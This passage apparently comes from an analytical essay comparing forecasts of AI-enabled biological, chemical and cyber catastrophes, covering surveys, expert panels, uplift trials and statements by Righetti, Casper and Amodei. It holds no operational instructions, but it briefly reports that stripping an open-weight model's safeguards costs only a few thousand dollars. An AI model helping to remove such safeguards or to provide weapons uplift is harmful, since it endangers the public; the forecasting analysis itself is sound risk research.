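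Righetti sets two conditions for showing that AI has reached this level. A controlled trial would have to find that AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus, and a panel of experts would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The Active Site trial is the closest existing test of the first condition. A rough 95% interval for the effect of models on its overall success rate runs from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 6. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of the 10-point threshold, at least for novices given eight weeks, but newer models might reach it.

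Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own estimates, which rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement with him is weaker support than independent estimates would be, because they had seen his model. His own 90% range for the risk with AI coaching runs from 0.15% to about 13%, so he was far less certain than the closeness of the medians suggests.

He also converts the risk into expected deaths, which rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, or to 50,000 if AI also helps people identify viruses that could cause a pandemic. In practice this would mean many years with no deaths and, rarely, an epidemic that might kill 2.5 million.

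### A panel on any serious harm from AI

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey about a much broader event. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

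If such an event does happen, both experts and superforecasters saw a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying gives the overall chances for the experts:

*by 2035:* 0.62 × 0.50 = 31%

*by 2031:* 0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5%, or about 16%.

The same calculations give about 35% and 18% for the superforecasters. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians isn't always the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of the event at 20%, 62% and 90%, and the chance that it happens by 2035, if it happens at all, at 80%, 50% and 20%. The medians multiply to 31%, but the experts' individual chances for the event happening by 2035 are 16%, 31% and 18%, with a median of 18%. The true panel figure could be lower or higher than 31%, depending on whether the people who thought the event likely also expected it early.

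A steady risk of about 4% a year would produce nearly the same numbers. Taken at face value, they imply that the panel didn't expect the risk to rise much from year to year, which is surprising given how fast the models were improving when it answered.

Forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponization by humans. Much of the 62% therefore doesn't involve misuse. The casualty threshold is also far easier to reach than the financial one. A single airliner crash could pass it, whereas even NotPetya caused far less damage than the financial threshold requires. The panel provides some evidence that cyber comes before biology, but its headline number isn't a forecast of either.

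The panel also forecast the chance of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1% and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The institute did not divide these figures by domain in its summary, so they don't show whether the cause would be a pathogen, a war or something else.

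### Losses from cybercrime

For cyber, forecasters can predict yearly losses directly. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the 2022 total. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly, with a one in four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case.

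Losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, but even the $70 billion forecast implies growth of only about 22% a year. Either the experts expected defences to improve, or they were cautious about extending a steep trend.

Many respondents thought the main cause would be deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages. AISI's simulated networks don't test deception, so a model's success on them is not a strong reason to raise this forecast. The $24 billion gap between the slow and rapid scenarios also isn't directly comparable with the $67.9 billion a year in added damage that Anterola and colleagues calculated, because their figure covers the whole world, while the panel predicted only losses reported to one American agency.

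### The numbers on one scale

An annual risk looks much smaller than a forecast for 2050, even when the two agree. If the annual chance *p* stays constant, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table applies this to ten years. The surveys didn't ask about that period, and the annual risk could easily change during it.

| Forecast | Event | Stated figure | Over about ten years |
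|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025: baseline | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% a year | 3% |
| Same, if AI matches top virologists | Same | 1.5% a year | 14% |
| Same, if AI helps novices make influenza but both safeguards are in place | Same | 0.4% a year | 4% |
| Righetti, 2025: baseline | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% a year | 1.5% |
| Same, with AI coaching | Same | 1% a year | 10% |
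| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-driven event, 50 deaths or $100 billion | 62% by 2050 | 31% |

The biology forecasts agree fairly well, given how little data the forecasters had. The baseline for all human-caused epidemics is about twice Righetti's baseline for lone attackers, which is plausible because it also includes epidemics caused by accidents, larger groups and states.

An epidemic that AI helped to cause would presumably also count as an AI-driven event with 50 deaths. If AI raised the ten-year risk of an epidemic from 3% to 14%, those 11 points would be more than a third of the panel's 31%, which would be hard to reconcile with the panel's view of weaponization as one of the less likely causes. If safeguards keep the risk to 4%, AI adds only about one point and the two surveys no longer conflict. Different people answered the surveys, so the panel may have trusted the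 safeguards more or thought biological attacks less likely.

### Why the Delphi study can't order the domains

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these exercises. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

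The experts ranked "weapons & cyberattacks" among the five most severe risks for the next five years. They gave it more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the danger. But this category includes malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons. An expert who feared only a pandemic and one who feared only an attack on the power grid could have given the same rating, so we can't tell from the study which hazard they expected first.

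Some of these dangers also fall under "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm from misuse, accidents and models that pursue goals of their own. Saeri and colleagues accept that help with making a bioweapon could belong in both categories. Adding the two percentages would therefore count some disasters twice.

The figures are also much higher than the other forecasts. For dangerous capabilities alone, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by late 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about a 16% chance by 2031 to an event that could kill as few as 50 people.

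Part of the explanation is probably that Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very worried experts can raise. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the mean is 5.9% and the median is 1%. The study's definition also includes intangible harm, and experts had to spread their probability over five levels of severity, which may have encouraged them to assign some to the worst level. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies, so the rankings deserve more weight than the percentages.

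### The Belfer Center's predictions

Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) on 15 October 2026. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists using AI. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack of this kind may occur.

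The computer scientist Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that the event must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These are the thresholds in the Californian and New York laws. The financial threshold is a hundredth of the one the Forecasting Research Institute's panel used, which should favour cyber. But the attack must also be terrorism, so a ransomware gang that did $2 billion in damage for money would presumably not count, even though the damage would exceed the legal threshold.

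Casper named biological, chemical and cyber attacks as the main candidates without choosing between them. He expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. This prediction is fairly broad, since only an attack using a well-protected closed model would prove it wrong. It still matters for policy, because it implies that the company with the best safeguards can't prevent the first attack by itself. Casper said that removing an open-weight model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that about 15,000 models without them were already available on Hugging Face.

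He was surest about cyber. He thought models such as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol might already be nearly strong enough to run large attacks on infrastructure or companies. He was less certain about biology and chemistry, because researchers publish less and no major incident has happened. He mentioned that people connected with the Red Fort attack in India had consulted models about substances such as ricin. This was apparently the November 2025 bombing in Delhi, so the attackers used a bomb despite their interest in poison.

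Casper saw "credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not now". Neither this nor Amodei's 2023 warning of a "substantial risk" includes a probability, so both are hard to score.

### Forecasts that have met their dates

The clearest error so far is the experts' forecast that models would not match top virologists until after 2030, which was at least five years too late. This is a good reason to distrust late forecasts for other biology tests. It doesn't show that the experts also underestimated the risk of epidemics, because judging how hard a test is for a model and judging how many people want to cause an epidemic are different skills.

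*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described a leading model that could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons by late 2025. The forecast was close for written work, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both adopted stronger biological safeguards by then. It looks premature for laboratory work, where Active Site found that AI gave novices at most modest help. No trial has measured how much AI would help a capable terrorist group.

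An older prediction erred in the other direction. Righetti cites a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar in which experts saw a 50% chance of a CBRN attack within five years. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, concludes that terrorists produced only fairly crude CBRN weapons in the two decades after 2003. Whether the survey was wrong depends on whether crude attacks count, but the feared mass casualties did not follow.

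In a cyber forecast that will soon be testable, Casper expects an open-weight model to match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. The date is based on the assumption that open models stay about six months behind closed ones. If the forecast is off by a few months, that would be stronger evidence about the lag than about the danger.

### Gravest, or next

Amodei's 2026 essay is the clearest recent case for putting biology first. He calls it "by far the area I'm most worried about" because of its potential for destruction and the difficulty of defending against it. He acknowledges that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, on a large scale and for state espionage, but gives them less attention because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. He is ranking the hazards by severity, so earlier cyberattacks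 don't contradict his ranking.

Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony gave a period of two or three years for biology, but his essay does not. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. He thinks the best objection to his view is that disturbed people may lack the patience for a project that takes months, or may not want a weapon that could infect them and can't be aimed. He answers that the motive has to appear only once. That is true, but when the harm arrives depends on how soon the motive appears, and his argument includes no estimate of how often it would.

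His evidence on ability is also less direct than it sounds. He wrote that by mid-2025 models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Anthropic's published trials mostly measured how well written plans scored, not how likely they were to work. Active Site's laboratory results were consistent with a doubling but not a tripling.

By September 2026, after the summer's AI break-ins, some writers were placing cyber ahead of biology. Philip Bobbitt, who served on President Clinton's National Security Council, listed an AI-designed cyberattack on critical infrastructure as the first threat and a contagious pathogen released by a small group or an individual as the second, according to Lidovky.cz's *Čtvrtstoletí od 11. září znásobuje teroristickou hrozbu umělá inteligence* (2026). He was numbering examples, so he may not have been predicting which would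 come first. McCallum described the two hazards in the same order a month later.

Bergen thinks terrorists will probably become able to create pathogens, although he spent much of the same article on how politicians had exaggerated such threats after 2001. He takes the warnings more seriously now because they come from leaders of the AI industry. But companies may benefit when people believe their products are powerful, so their spending on safeguards is better evidence that they mean what they say. Amodei says Anthropic's filters for bioweapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models.

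The fact that cyber came first isn't enough to show that biology comes next. Cyber advanced through inexpensive attempts and instant feedback, which laboratory work lacks, so forecasters can't predict the timetable for pathogens just by adding a year or two to the one for cyber. That order also skips chemistry, where a small attack may need less new skill than a biological one.

The table sets out what each person or group put first, and what they meant by it. None of them put nuclear weapons first.

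| Who and when | Meaning of arrival | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Catastrophe; also the order in which to build tests | Biology |
| UK government, October 2023 | Likelihood and impact of harm up to 2025 | Digital risks, including fraud and cyber |
| OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Threshold declared | Biology and chemistry at High; cyber at Critical |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Catastrophe, ranked by severity | Biology |
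| Manheim, February 2026 | Uplift to novices | Chemistry |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, June 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Infrastructure errors and cyberattacks |
| Saeri and colleagues, June 2026 | Catastrophe within five years | No order, because weapons and cyber share a category |
| Brobst, 2026 | Most of the physical harm | Guns and explosives, outside the four domains |
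| Bobbitt, September 2026 | List of threats without dates | Cyber, then biology |
| Casper and colleagues, October 2026 | Terrorist attack with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Cyber, biology or chemistry; Casper finds the evidence firmest for cyber |
| McCallum, October 2026 | Effects already visible, with a separate judgement of importance | Cyber is already here; biology carries the greatest weight |
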